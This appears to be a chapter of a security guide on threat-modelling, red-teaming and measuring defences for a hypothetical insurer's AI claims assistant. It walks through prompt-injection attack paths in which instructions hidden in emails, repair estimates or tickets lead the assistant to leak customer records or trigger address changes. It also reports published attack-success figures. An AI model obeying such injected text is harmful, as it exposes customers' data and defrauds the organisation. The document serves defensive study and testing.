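When an attack needs several steps, their efforts are added together. When the attacker can choose between alternatives, only the easiest counts. Getting the record therefore takes the attacker three days. If the insurer repairs C2, so that an email's contents and destination must belong to the same customer, the first branch is closed and the easiest attack takes four days. Fixing this real fault adds only one day. If the insurer also stops the assistant from changing addresses, the easiest attack takes ten days. The estimates are guesses, but the tree shows that the two repairs are much more effective together than either is alone.

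Some old evidence suggests that attack trees help people find threats. In an experiment with 63 students, cited by Scandariato and colleagues, those using attack trees tended to identify more threats than those using misuse cases, which are written descriptions of how someone could abuse each function. The experiment didn't assess whether the threats were correct. A tree also covers only the goal at its root, so if nobody at the insurer thinks of fraudulent claims as a goal, no tree will include them.

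### MAESTRO

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, Outcome) is a threat-modelling method for AI agents. It divides a system into seven layers: the model, the data operations, the agent framework that turns the model's output into tool calls, the infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the ecosystem of users and other agents. The analyst looks for threats within each layer and for attacks that cross layers.

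In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) modelled the threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets AI shopping agents pay for things. They described attackers by their access, knowledge and goals, catalogued 48 threats and rated eight of them high-risk in at least one way of deploying the protocol. No complete public deployment existed, so they built their own test system and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

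One of these attacks has three steps. A user wants a camera for no more than $50. An update to the shopping agent has loosened the instructions of the component that should flag purchases over the user's limit. The merchant's catalogue contains a claim that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and the merchant's quoting tool returns a price range with no named payee. The agent turns this into permission to pay anybody up to $80. The user sees no warning and approves, and the merchant charges $80. Every signature in the transaction is valid. The attack fails if any step is missing, so somebody reviewing the steps separately could easily rate each as minor.

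*Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applies MAESTRO to an agent that monitors networks, claims that STRIDE and other older methods can't follow a threat through an agent's memory, planning and use of tools. That seems too strong, since an analyst can draw an agent's memory as a data store, though a list of layers is a good reminder to do so. For the claims assistant, the monitoring layer is probably the most useful, because it would lead the insurer to consider whether a thief could look up so few records a day that C3, the alert on unusual look-ups, never goes off. The ecosystem layer adds less, because the insurer has only one agent.

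### Three attack paths for the claims assistant

The insurer can now write out whole paths. These three differ in how much a catalogue would have helped to find them.

The misdirected reply uses the loophole in C2. A policyholder hides instructions in an email that make the assistant send another customer's details to the policyholder's own address on file. This is a standard attack, and its steps are already on the insurer's control map as ATLAS entries. The claim to test is that no text in an incoming email can cause a record to be sent to an address not on that record. No test is needed to see that C2, as now worded, fails this. Once the insurer has repaired C2, a tester can set up two fictitious customers, put an invented word in one customer's record and try to get that word sent to the other. The tester should also compare the look-ups with the replies, since the assistant might translate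 or paraphrase what it sends.

The changed-address attack uses an AI-specific step to exploit an ordinary permission fault. The insurer gave the assistant the same database account as its call-centre software, and that account can change addresses because call-centre staff need to. An attacker hides instructions in a repair estimate, and when the assistant reads the estimate, it replaces the victim's address with the attacker's. The attacker then writes in from the new address and asks for the file. Even the repaired C2 allows this, because the contents and the destination now belong to the same customer. The claim about misdirected replies also remains true, because the record goes to an address listed on it. So the insurer needs a separate claim: "No request made with the assistant's account can change the contact address on a customer record." Testing this doesn't involve the model. Someone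 logs in with the assistant's account, tries each way of changing an address, and checks whether the database rejects it.

The split claim depends on the insurer's own rule about small claims. A policyholder sends 25 emails over a few months, each with an invented repair estimate for $390. The assistant handles each email separately and opens a ticket, and the payments program pays out $9,750 in all. The emails contain no hidden instructions, every reply goes to the right person, and the look-ups are normal, so C1, C2 and C3 all work as designed. No general catalogue could include this path, because the $400 limit exists only at this insurer. The security claim to test might be that no bank account can receive more than $400 in twelve months from claims that no employee has reviewed. Two fictitious insurance claims in a test copy of the system are enough to refute it. The insurer may decide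 to accept some of this fraud, because reviewing small claims also costs money, but then it should choose a higher figure and test that.

Each claim specifies an outcome that must not happen, so a single counterexample refutes it. "The assistant is robust against prompt injection" doesn't work as a test claim, because people could argue about whether a result refutes it. A precise claim also has clear limits. The one about misdirected replies covers only text in emails, so the insurer would need another for text in repair estimates.

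Ranking the paths requires a judgement about this particular system. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, gives a "token wasting" attack a higher severity score in one scenario than in its general list, because the attacker in that scenario needs no special privileges. The claims assistant is similarly exposed, since anyone can email it. The two thefts of records should probably rank above the split claim, because an attacker could repeat them for one customer after another. Even so, the insurer might test the changed address first, because that takes only about an hour.

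### How complete and repeatable threat models are

All this depends on people finding the paths, and the measurements of how well they do so aren't encouraging. The most detailed measurements are old. Over three successive years of a course, Scandariato and colleagues had 57 master's students in computer science apply STRIDE to a newspaper publishing system. The students overlooked 64% to 69% of the threats that applied, and 19% to 24% of the threats they reported were wrong.

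Results also varied widely between teams. Of the ten teams in the first two years, the best found 53 correct threats and missed 2, while the weakest found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent more hours did not reliably find more threats. The students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed, which is worrying if an insurer relies on its analysts to say when a threat model is finished.

The subjects were students new to STRIDE, so experienced analysts may do better. A more basic limit on the completeness figures is that the researchers counted a threat as missed only if it appeared in STRIDE's own threat trees, and as correct only if it clearly matched an entry there. A threat like the split claim could therefore never have counted as missed, and a team that reported one might have had it marked as an error.

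The exercise still seems to have helped. Before using STRIDE, the third-year teams all neglected the requirements for checking users' identities, although their instructions explicitly asked for them. Afterwards they specified requirements such as strong passwords and sessions that expire. There were only four teams, so Scandariato and colleagues treat this as a preliminary observation.

Changing the procedure may not help much. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated a comparison between analysing a diagram element by element and analysing it interaction by interaction. According to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), the teams working by interaction did better, but the differences in productivity and precision weren't statistically significant.

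Threat-modelling methods made for AI also have gaps. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three of them to a real system that closely resembles the claims assistant. It uses language models to process customers' emails and PDF attachments and to write market reports. They compared the results with OWASP's top ten risks for language models. Two methods identified prompt injection in all four processes examined, but the third, based on STRIDE, missed it. None of the three identified supply-chain vulnerabilities or excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than it should have. The changed address depends on excessive agency. The study covered only one system, so other systems might give different results, and the researchers had to judge which findings matched which OWASP entry.

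Seven of the system's developers reviewed the findings, and one said they wouldn't on their own have caught data leaking through cloud services. So even an incomplete method can help a team with little security experience.

Language models can do some of the threat modelling, though not reliably yet. Aviv and colleagues ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to generate STRIDE threats, once for each of the five ways of deploying the payment protocol. The output fully or partly covered 32 of their 48 threats. Two outside specialists agreed that the other 16 were valid. Another language model had judged which threats were missing, and nobody checked those 16 judgements against the tool's output, so the true coverage may be a little higher. STRIDE-GPT produced no threats that the MAESTRO catalogue lacked, but both methods could have missed the same ones.

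Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested eight language models in 52 configurations on sorting threats to 5G mobile networks into STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or well enough for reliable threat modelling. Classifying a threat that somebody has already described is also easier than finding the split claim.

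People agree much more when they rate threats someone else has found. Aviv and colleagues had eight raters score threats from their catalogue, and 111 of the 120 ratings fell in the same severity band as the original rating. The raters had a detailed scoring guide and two practice examples. An insurer can probably get consistent rankings this way, but they can include only the threats on the list.

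### Checking the model against a catalogue

The quality of a threat model depends on the person who made it, whereas a control map starts from the same published list for everyone. The usual answer is to use both. The insurer should draw its own model first, because people who begin with a list tend to look for what is on it. It then goes through ATLAS and the OWASP lists and considers where on the diagram each entry could occur, which helps catch threats that a weak analyst missed. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found the gap around excessive agency by making this kind of comparison.

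This works well for known, general attacks, provided the catalogue covers the right part of a system's life. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main public sources and finds large differences between them. AVID, an open database of AI vulnerabilities, covers the development of AI systems but not their deployment or operation, so it would be little help with an assistant already in service. The AI Incident Database has more than 1,300 incidents, but contributors often leave optional fields such as attacker intent and type of failure empty, so an analyst who searched by those fields would miss many relevant cases.

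Even a perfect catalogue wouldn't reveal the split claim, and it would list the techniques behind the changed address only separately. The insurer could tick off RAG poisoning and excessive agency on different rows without noticing that together they defeat C2. A catalogue also can't correct the diagram. If the team has left out the flow from the ticket queue to the payments program, the money will still be at risk even if the team has an answer for every entry in ATLAS.

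For those gaps the insurer needs people who know the business. A claims handler or a fraud investigator would probably think of the split claim within minutes, though they may never have seen a data-flow diagram and may not need one. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues studied what helps people check a threat analysis in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (2025). According to a summary by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, written descriptions of the system and the threats were sometimes more useful than the diagrams for judging whether an analysis was complete. The insurer could give its claims handlers two pages on how the assistant processes a claim and ask how they would cheat it.

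## Planning and running a red-team exercise or an adversary emulation

Suppose the insurer has repaired C2, so that a customer's details can go only to that customer, and has removed the assistant's ability to change addresses. This blocks both email-based record thefts in its threat model. Then a claims handler who has read the description of the assistant points out that the assistant writes tickets, and that staff change an address whenever they receive a ticket requesting it. An attacker could perhaps get the assistant to write a ticket that leads an employee to change the address.

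Whether the attack works depends on the filter, the model and how carefully busy people read tickets. The insurer can't find that out from a diagram, so someone with permission has to try it.

### Five kinds of exercise

Security staff use several names for an authorised attack, often loosely. The exercises are easiest to tell apart by what each is meant to find out.

| Exercise | Question |
|---|---|
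| Penetration test | Which weaknesses in this system could someone exploit? |
| Red-team exercise | Could an attacker reach this goal by any route, and would staff notice in time? |
| Adversary emulation | How would the defences cope with the way this known attacker, or type of attacker, works? |
| Automated attack simulation | Do the controls still react to a fixed set of known attack steps? |
| Joint exercise of attackers and defenders ("purple teaming") | What do the defenders see at each step, and what should they change? |

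A penetration tester might report 20 weaknesses, none of which leads to the customer records, whereas a red team might need only one weakness to reach them. The red team usually keeps the exercise secret from most of the staff because their reaction is part of the test.

A full emulation plan can be long and expensive to carry out. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), a privately funded research group, therefore also publishes short ones. According to MITRE CTID's *Published Projects*, these "micro emulation plans" cover a few key techniques, and organisations without a red team can run them with automated tools. An automated simulation is cheap enough to repeat every week, but it includes only the steps someone has programmed.

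In a joint exercise, the attackers carry out one step, the defenders look for it in their logs, and both teams discuss what they saw. This is probably the fastest way to improve an alert. It is a poor test of whether the defenders would have noticed the attack unprompted, since they know it is coming.

The insurer wants to know whether the ticket attack works and whether anyone would notice, so it needs a red-team exercise.

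### Objective, rules and attacker profile

The exercise starts with an objective narrow enough that the team can tell whether they met it. The insurer's objective might be to find out whether someone with a repair shop's account can obtain another person's customer file, and whether the insurer would notice within a day. With an objective like "test the assistant's security", the team could spend a month getting the assistant to say rude things and never test whether customer files are protected.

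The organisation and its red team next agree on written rules of engagement. Sinha and colleagues say these should cover the scope, the threat model, limits that the team must not cross, legal protection for the testers, and deadlines for disclosing and fixing what they find. The organisation is responsible for defining the outcomes and attackers it cares about, and the red team for contributing its experience and staying within the agreed limits.

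For the claims assistant, the rules should put real customers and repair shops out of scope, because neither has agreed to take part. They should also protect the employee who might be fooled by a ticket from punishment, since staff who fear it will hide mistakes. If the insurer rents its model, it also needs the developer's permission, because a developer that mistook the exercise for a crime could cut off the insurer's account. Sinha and colleagues note that the usage policies of leading AI companies often don't protect good-faith security research.

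The team then chooses an attacker profile, which sets out the attacker's goals, resources and methods. Sinha and colleagues recommend building it from threat intelligence and the system's own telemetry (its recorded events), and updating it often. One source is published incidents, such as a campaign in version 20 of ATT&CK in which, according to MITRE, attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government systems. Another is MITRE CTID's *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (2026), which maps attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to ATLAS. The investigators drew the attacks as sequences to identify chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on. Including a chokepoint in an exercise is useful because a control that works there could block several attacks.

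Neither source describes people who defraud insurers, so the insurer's own fraud files are probably more useful here. A profile drawn from them might be a patient fraudster with a few weeks to spare, average technical skill and no access to the filter's scores. The red team should stick to that profile. If it reaches the records with a method that only an intelligence service has the resources to use, the finding applies to a different attacker.

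The profile should include ordinary methods too. The security company Group-IB's 2026 crime report describes how one stolen credential for a chatbot integration led to unauthorised access at more than 700 organisations. The attacker used the integration as its designers intended, without exploiting a core vulnerability. A team that only typed prompts into the chatbot would not have tested that path.

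### Starting from an assumed compromise

A red team can begin outside the organisation, or the organisation can give it some access and assume that an attacker would have got that far. The insurer could provide a working account for the page where repair shops upload estimates, so the team does not have to steal one.

The main benefit is that the team gets to test the later steps. If the team had a 50% chance of success at each of three opening steps, it would reach the fourth in only one exercise out of eight. The insurer would pay for eight exercises, on average, to test its last control once. Skilled testers are also expensive. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes manual red-teaming as too slow and costly for frequent use.

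Because the insurer skips the step of stealing a repair shop's account, it won't learn how hard the theft is or whether anybody would notice it. The account it hands over may also be better than one a thief could get, for instance if real accounts lock after an unusual log-in and the test account doesn't.

The insurer could also assume that the attacker already controls the model. A tester would then send requests directly to the tools, in the model's place. This follows David C's advice to plan for whatever an attacker could do with the agent's tools, and it tests permissions and C2 clearly, without depending on how the model happens to respond. It doesn't test C1 or the model's own resistance, and it may overstate the danger, since an attacker working through hidden text might not be able to steer the model so precisely.

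### An exercise for the claims assistant

The insurer's plan might have five steps, each with a goal and a point at which the team must stop.

| Step | Kind | Goal | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | Log in as a repair shop | The test account works (assumed compromise) |
| 2 | AI-specific | Have the assistant read the team's document | The log shows that it has retrieved the document |
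| 3 | AI-specific | Have the assistant open a ticket asking for a new address for a fictitious customer | One such ticket is in the queue |
| 4 | Ordinary | Have an employee act on the ticket | One address on one fictitious record has changed |
| 5 | Both | Have the assistant send that customer's file to the new address | One message reaches the team's mailbox |

None of these steps breaks the repaired controls. The assistant never changes an address itself, and the file goes to the address on its own record. C3 may not raise an alert either, because looking up one record is normal. If the attack succeeds, the insurer will have found a gap between two departments, where staff trust a ticket because it comes from an internal system, even though a stranger may have determined the request in it.

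A controller, who knows the whole plan, decides what happens when a step fails. If C1 catches every document the team tries within an agreed time, the controller records that as a success for C1, then puts the ticket in the queue by hand so that step 4 can go ahead. The final report must show where the controller stepped in, or a reader may think the team completed the whole attack without help.

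### Running it safely

Steps 2, 3 and 5 can first run in a separate copy of the system. The insurer should check that the copy is separate, and not rely on a "test" label on a diagram, because in 2026 some tests of AI agents reached real organisations. Someone who didn't build the copy should try to reach the real mail server, customer database, payments program and an outside website from inside it, and every attempt should fail. They should also look for live passwords, which people easily copy along with the settings.

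Staff don't work in the test copy, so step 4 must take place in the real system. There, the assistant might retrieve the team's document while answering a real customer, a risk peculiar to this kind of system. To prevent this, the team should attach the document to a fictitious claim, have the database restrict it to that claim, and delete it afterwards. The document's instructions should also name only the fictitious customer, but this is a weaker safeguard because the model could misread them.

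Everything the team creates should carry a mark, such as the invented word used in the test for misdirected replies, and every new address should belong to the insurer. The marks make it easy to clean up and to prove what left the system. If a real attack happens in the same week, the controller can also use them to check whether a suspicious message belongs to the exercise.

The insurer also needs a stop procedure. It should specify who can stop the exercise (ideally anyone involved), how to reach the controller at any hour, and what the controller switches off. Reasons to stop include an unmarked record in the results, a message to an outside address, or slow service for real customers. The assistant makes 40,000 tool calls a day, about 28 a minute, so a five-minute delay could allow another 139. The controller should cancel the assistant's access to the tools, because the model may not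 obey a typed instruction to stop, and should rehearse this before the exercise starts.

### Evidence, debrief and retest

During the exercise, the team logs each action with the time, the exact text used, the model version, the resulting tool calls and the outcome. It should log failures too, because a model can respond differently to the same text, and the findings should show if an attack took 19 attempts to work. The defenders keep their own log of what they saw. Comparing the two logs can show, for instance, that the team had the file at 10:40 and that no employee became suspicious until 16:15, or at all.

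Sinha and colleagues say that at the debrief the red team should demonstrate the weakness and represent its risk fairly, and the organisation should work with the team on a remedy. Many findings about models have no complete remedy. Sinha and colleagues compare them to Spectre, a family of processor flaws that engineers can't fully patch, and suggest reporting them as a class, with each working attack as an instance. If the insurer blocks the wording of one document and closes the finding, it has dealt with only one instance of prompt injection. A better repair would be for staff to confirm every change of address using the customer's old contact details, which would work however the attacker phrased the instructions.

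If the fault is in someone else's product, the insurer and the team should also report it to the supplier. Sinha and colleagues describe a case where this process was incomplete. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

The retest begins with the original attack and should then include variations, such as a ticket asking for a new telephone number, because people tend to fix only what the report describes. Srivastava and colleagues consider red-teaming a recurring task, especially after structural changes to an application. For the insurer, a new model or tool would count as such a change. The insurer could also automate the steps that don't need an employee and run them weekly between exercises.

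### Emulation tools for AI systems

Caldera, MITRE's free adversary emulation platform, is a natural choice for this automation. ADMIN Magazine explains that Caldera's basic units are "abilities", each of which performs one attack step. Users can run the same playbook repeatedly, adjusting their defences between runs to see whether the result changes.

In early 2023 MITRE released two plugins for attacks on AI systems. Arsenal adds the attack steps, and Almanac helps users build sequences of ATLAS techniques. Most of the abilities that *Arsenal* lists for June 2023 would suit an intruder already inside a network. They find network services, graphics processors and saved model files, gain access to a model running on a server, and prepare an attack on it. One ready-made attacker, "Tensormancer", finds a model file and stages an image for it to classify.

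None of these abilities involves a language model with tools. If the insurer rents its model, it has no model files for Arsenal to find, so the plugin would add little beyond the ordinary network steps. The plugin also seems to have gone some time without updates, as a November 2024 record at Ecosyste.ms, a registry of open-source software, dates its last code change to August 2023.

CTID has been working on playbooks for AI red-teaming and emulation, which are closer to what the insurer needs. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) listed them among the goals for that year. In May 2026 Cunningham and Dotter reported that the project had produced guidance, playbook structures and first scenarios, including the one about prompt injection against company chatbots. The supporting code uses Ansible, a tool for setting up computers automatically, so that a tester can swap one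 model for another. The insurer could therefore run the same attack before and after changing its model. Cunningham and Dotter described the code's public release and new Caldera plugins as planned.

MITRE may not have released the playbooks yet. By 4 December 2026, MITRE CTID's *Blog Posts* listed five later articles, none of which announced them. However, MITRE does deliver some of these projects, and it could have published the emulation code without a blog post. In August, one of the 16 repositories in the ATLAS GitHub account held the ATLAS Agent, a question-answering tool that had still been a plan in May. CTID also had broader plans for 2026. In *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function*, Sundar (2026) promised tools for emulation and threat hunting, together with simulated environments to run them in.

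For now, the insurer should expect to write its own playbook. Even a finished chatbot playbook would probably stop at step 3 of the insurer's plan, when the model follows the injected instruction.

### AI red-teaming as a branch of cyber red-teaming

The insurer's exercise needs people who can manipulate a model and people who can trace an attack through permissions and ticket queues, but few teams have both. Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that AI red-teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming, the older practice of attacking computer networks and software.

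Their evidence includes a literature review that several of them had worked on, covering 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. They compared the stages of an engagement that the two groups of papers mention:

- All the AI papers described exploiting an AI component. None mentioned pre-engagement (agreeing on goals and rules), scanning, vulnerability analysis or exploiting ordinary software.
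- The cyber papers covered the stages better, but none described exploiting an AI component.

This contrast may exaggerate the difference in practice. Companies rarely publish their red-team reports, and an academic paper about a new attack on a model doesn't need rules of engagement. The way the review sorted papers could also explain part of the contrast, since it might well have classed a paper about a cyber team attacking a model as an AI paper. The review is good evidence that the two research communities write about different things, but weaker evidence about what professional teams do.

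Merging AI red-teaming with cyber red-teaming would give AI testers access to established working rules, disclosure procedures and well-maintained tools. Most tools for attacking AI are unmaintained research code. Cyber red-teaming has also adapted to new technology before, including the internet, cloud services and connected devices. AI specialists would contribute knowledge of how models fail and how to test systems that behave differently from one run to the next. CISA's *AI Red Teaming*, from November 2024, takes a similar position. It treats AI red-teaming as part of software testing and evaluation, a field more than four decades old, and urges AI evaluators to build on that field's existing methods.

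Other people think that AI differs too much from ordinary software for this to work. Sinha and colleagues report that they want separate centres for disclosing AI flaws and separate bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) with their own rules, and that they fear cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security*, an account of a panel of practitioners, also presents AI red-teaming as fundamentally different from traditional security work, covering harmful behaviour and misuse as well as break-ins.

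That last point is somewhat persuasive. A network specialist has no particular skill in judging whether a chatbot's advice could harm a depressed teenager. Sinha and colleagues sensibly suggest bringing in psychologists for such cases, but if they make up most of a project, it isn't obvious why a security team should lead it. Separate disclosure centres could also make sense for flaws that affect many developers' models and have no patch.

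Sinha and colleagues seem clearly right about the claims assistant. The attack passes through a document, a model, a ticket and a person, so two teams that each tested half of that path could both report finding nothing serious. The insurer can run a joint exercise regardless of which institutions eventually handle disclosure.

### What success and failure prove

If the team gets the file, the insurer knows that a path to it exists in the tested version. One success doesn't show how often the attack would work, whether real criminals would try it, or how many other paths there are.

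A team's failure to break the controls proves much less than a success would. The team might try 200 documents in 20 working days, while the assistant reads 200,000 emails. If an attack works once in 1,000 attempts, the team has an 82% chance of never seeing it succeed in 200 tries. The team may also have missed a better idea. The report should therefore specify who tried, for how long, with what access and by which methods, so that readers can judge how much weight to give the failure.

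Emulation can also only reproduce what attackers have already done. Someone has to detect an attack, investigate it and publish the details before others can copy it. Yin (2026), in *Autonomous Threat Emulation and Detection Using Agentic AI*, complains that traditional emulation leaves defenders with static tests that quickly become obsolete. The problem is worse for AI agents, because the public record of attacks on them is short. No emulation plan would have included the insurer's ticket attack, but emulation is still worth doing because many attackers reuse methods that work.

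### The "security theater" criticism

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) asked whether AI red-teaming was security theatre, a measure that reassures people without making them much safer. Companies and regulators were promoting it as a key way to manage AI's risks, but it was unclear what the term meant, what role it could play in regulation and how it related to conventional red-teaming.

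The best-known AI red-teaming exercise of the time was a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, held in partnership with the White House, in which participants tried to make language models misbehave by typing prompts. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that some experts considered this closer to stress-testing software than to traditional red-teaming. A company could hold such a contest and announce that it had red-teamed its model without learning anything about the system around it.

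Some exercises have become more systematic since then. At DEF CON 2024 the organisers simulated a realistic evaluation of a language model, and CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) found the event less flashy and more procedural. Public exercises have also addressed the complaint that companies' own teams are too uniform and too close to the product. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot exercise that NIST ran in autumn 2024, open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 participants attacked three language models in set scenarios, such as getting a meal planner to give harmful advice about food. The organisers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for an exercise on office software from four suppliers.

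These exercises bring in people with more varied backgrounds, and their defined scenarios make the results easier to compare. But the participants mainly tried to produce bad outputs. Someone attacking the claims assistant this way could show that it writes an improper ticket, but would not find out what an employee does with that ticket.

So the criticism still applies to a good deal of AI red-teaming. In 2025 Sinha and colleagues, including Feffer, still objected that researchers chase small improvements in attack success rates and neglect the consequences of an attack. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) goes further and recommends that red teams examine how an organisation governs a system and challenge the assumptions behind its design from the start. Before writing any malicious documents, a red team at the insurer could ask why an assistant that reads strangers' mail needs access to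 every customer's record.

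## Measuring how often a preventive control stops an attack

A red-team exercise can show that hidden instructions get past C1, the insurer's injection filter, but it doesn't reliably show how often, because the team usually moves on once something works. The insurer needs a trial to measure that. Testers make a set number of attempts and count how many reach a stated goal. The share that succeed is the attack success rate.

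### Setting up a trial of C1

A test should count an attack as successful only if the system completes a harmful action. In a test copy with fictitious customers, that action might be delivering an invented word from one customer's record to another customer's mailbox. The attack has failed if the assistant writes "I will send you the file" but sends nothing, and it has succeeded if the assistant attaches the file to a harmless-looking note about repair times.

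Adding conditions to the definition of a successful attack can change the measured rate a lot. In a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also completed its user's legitimate task. That condition would make C1 look more effective than it is, because a thief who sends a made-up enquiry doesn't care whether the agent answers it well.

The testers should fix the number of attempts in advance. If they stop as soon as an attack works, the measured rate depends partly on when they stopped. The insurer might choose 20 scenarios, each combining one harmful action with one place to hide the instructions, and allow 50 attempts at each. It should run the trial with C1 on and with C1 off. It also needs runs without C2, because the repaired address rule would stop these thefts at the last step and hide C1's failures. It should also send 1,000 ordinary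 customer emails through each version to see how much legitimate work the controls block.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Controls switched on | Thefts in 1,000 attempts | Scenarios with at least one theft, of 20 | Ordinary emails handled without staff, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 12 | 970 |
| C1 | 20 | 7 | 955 |
| C2, as repaired | 0 | 0 | 960 |
| C1 and C2 | 0 | 0 | 945 |

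C1 stopped two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, cutting the success rate from 6% to 2%. Although 98% of attempts failed with C1 on, the insurer would overstate its effect by reporting that it stops 98% of attacks, because 94% failed without it when the model ignored or misunderstood the hidden instructions. C1 also passed an extra 15 ordinary emails in every 1,000 to staff, or 150 a day.

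Anthropic makes the same kind of comparison in its July 2026 system card (a developer's safety report) for Claude Opus 5. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 programming scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against the model alone and 0.18% against the model with "probes", which inspect incoming text for injected instructions much as C1 does. The number of scenarios with at least one success fell from 13 to 4.

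For another model, Claude Mythos 5, the probes barely changed the rate per attempt, but the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11. The probes seem unlikely to have helped the attacker, because chance can easily move the totals by this much when there are so few successes. The insurer should therefore repeat its trial before it trusts a small difference.

The system card also shows why results should include how often a model completes legitimate requests. In a test of harmful requests from users, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92% of malicious programming requests and Opus 5 refused 89%. But Sonnet 5 completed only 92% of the harmless and dual-use requests (those with both good and bad uses), while Opus 5 completed 99.8%. A buyer who saw only the refusal rates would probably choose Sonnet 5 without knowing that it completed fewer legitimate requests.

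### Checking the grader

A short program can check a mailbox for an invented word with little risk of error. If the assistant might translate or paraphrase a record, evaluators have to judge each reply, usually with another language model when there are thousands.

This grader's errors matter most when successes are rare. Suppose it detects 90% of real thefts and wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts as thefts. In the run with C1 on, it would flag 18 of the 20 real thefts and about 10 failed attempts, so the insurer would report about 28 thefts. People should therefore check every reported success and a random sample of the reported failures, without seeing the grader's verdict first.

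A grader that was accurate last year may not be accurate now. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of Beam, a language model, handled this problem when grading the quality of conversations. Every two weeks they collected new ratings for the latest version, with five people rating each pair of answers. They found that the qualities that mattered most to people shifted as the model improved. Attack trials probably have a similar problem, since a new model may leak a record in a way that is new to the grader. The insurer should therefore repeat the human check whenever it changes models.

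### Known attacks and adapted attacks

The insurer can take its attacks from a published collection or have testers write them for this system. A fixed collection is cheap and lets the insurer repeat exactly the same test after every update, which helps it notice when an update has broken something. It is much less useful for predicting how often C1 would stop new attacks.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured this difference in January 2025. The researchers used AgentDojo, a free test environment from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, an agent working on a legitimate task encounters text that tries to divert it to a malicious one, and the attack succeeds if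 the agent completes the malicious task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks better than most models.

The researchers then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The success rate rose from 11% to 81%.

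By CAISI's own description, 11% is the rate for the strongest of AgentDojo's baseline attacks, and 81% is the rate for the strongest new attack. Second-hand accounts disagree about whether the 11% refers to baseline attacks or baseline defences. Because the two figures compare attacks, the rise doesn't mean that anybody removed or weakened a defence.

Developers have since replaced that model, so the 81% doesn't describe current ones. The method is still worth copying, because setting some tasks aside let the researchers tell whether an attack worked in general or only on the tasks they had practised on. The new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking environments, so a thief may not need to know the insurer's system in detail.

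CAISI also recommends reporting each malicious task separately. Five tasks had an average success rate of 57%, but they differed greatly in how often they succeeded and how much harm they would do. One was sending an innocuous email to a stranger. Another was downloading and running a malicious program, which succeeded often and could enable many further attacks. If the insurer averaged record thefts together with impolite replies, it could improve its score by reducing impolite replies without preventing any more thefts.

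Adaptive evaluations of published defences have generally found that attackers who tailor their attacks to a defence get past it more often than not. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two of these evaluations.

Fixed collections of attacks also become less useful over time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest with about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. On a set of attacks drawn from the contest, most models failed within ten attempts in nearly all the situations tested. By mid-2026 Anthropic had stopped using this set because its models scored at or near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise drops two older injection tests that recent models had saturated. The models have surely become harder to attack, but the old test can't show how much of the improvement extends to attacks that aren't in it.

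### A public competition against 13 models

A contest is one way to get a steady supply of new attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran one with government institutes and AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

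These rates depend heavily on what the organisers counted. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, but about half of these did not count because the reply failed the checks. The higher figure would be the relevant one for the claims assistant, because the thief is the user receiving the reply and no employee reads most replies.

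The success rate depends just as much on the denominator. Participants could try an attack, look at the response, and submit only the promising ones for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Counting by scenario changes the result again. Only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

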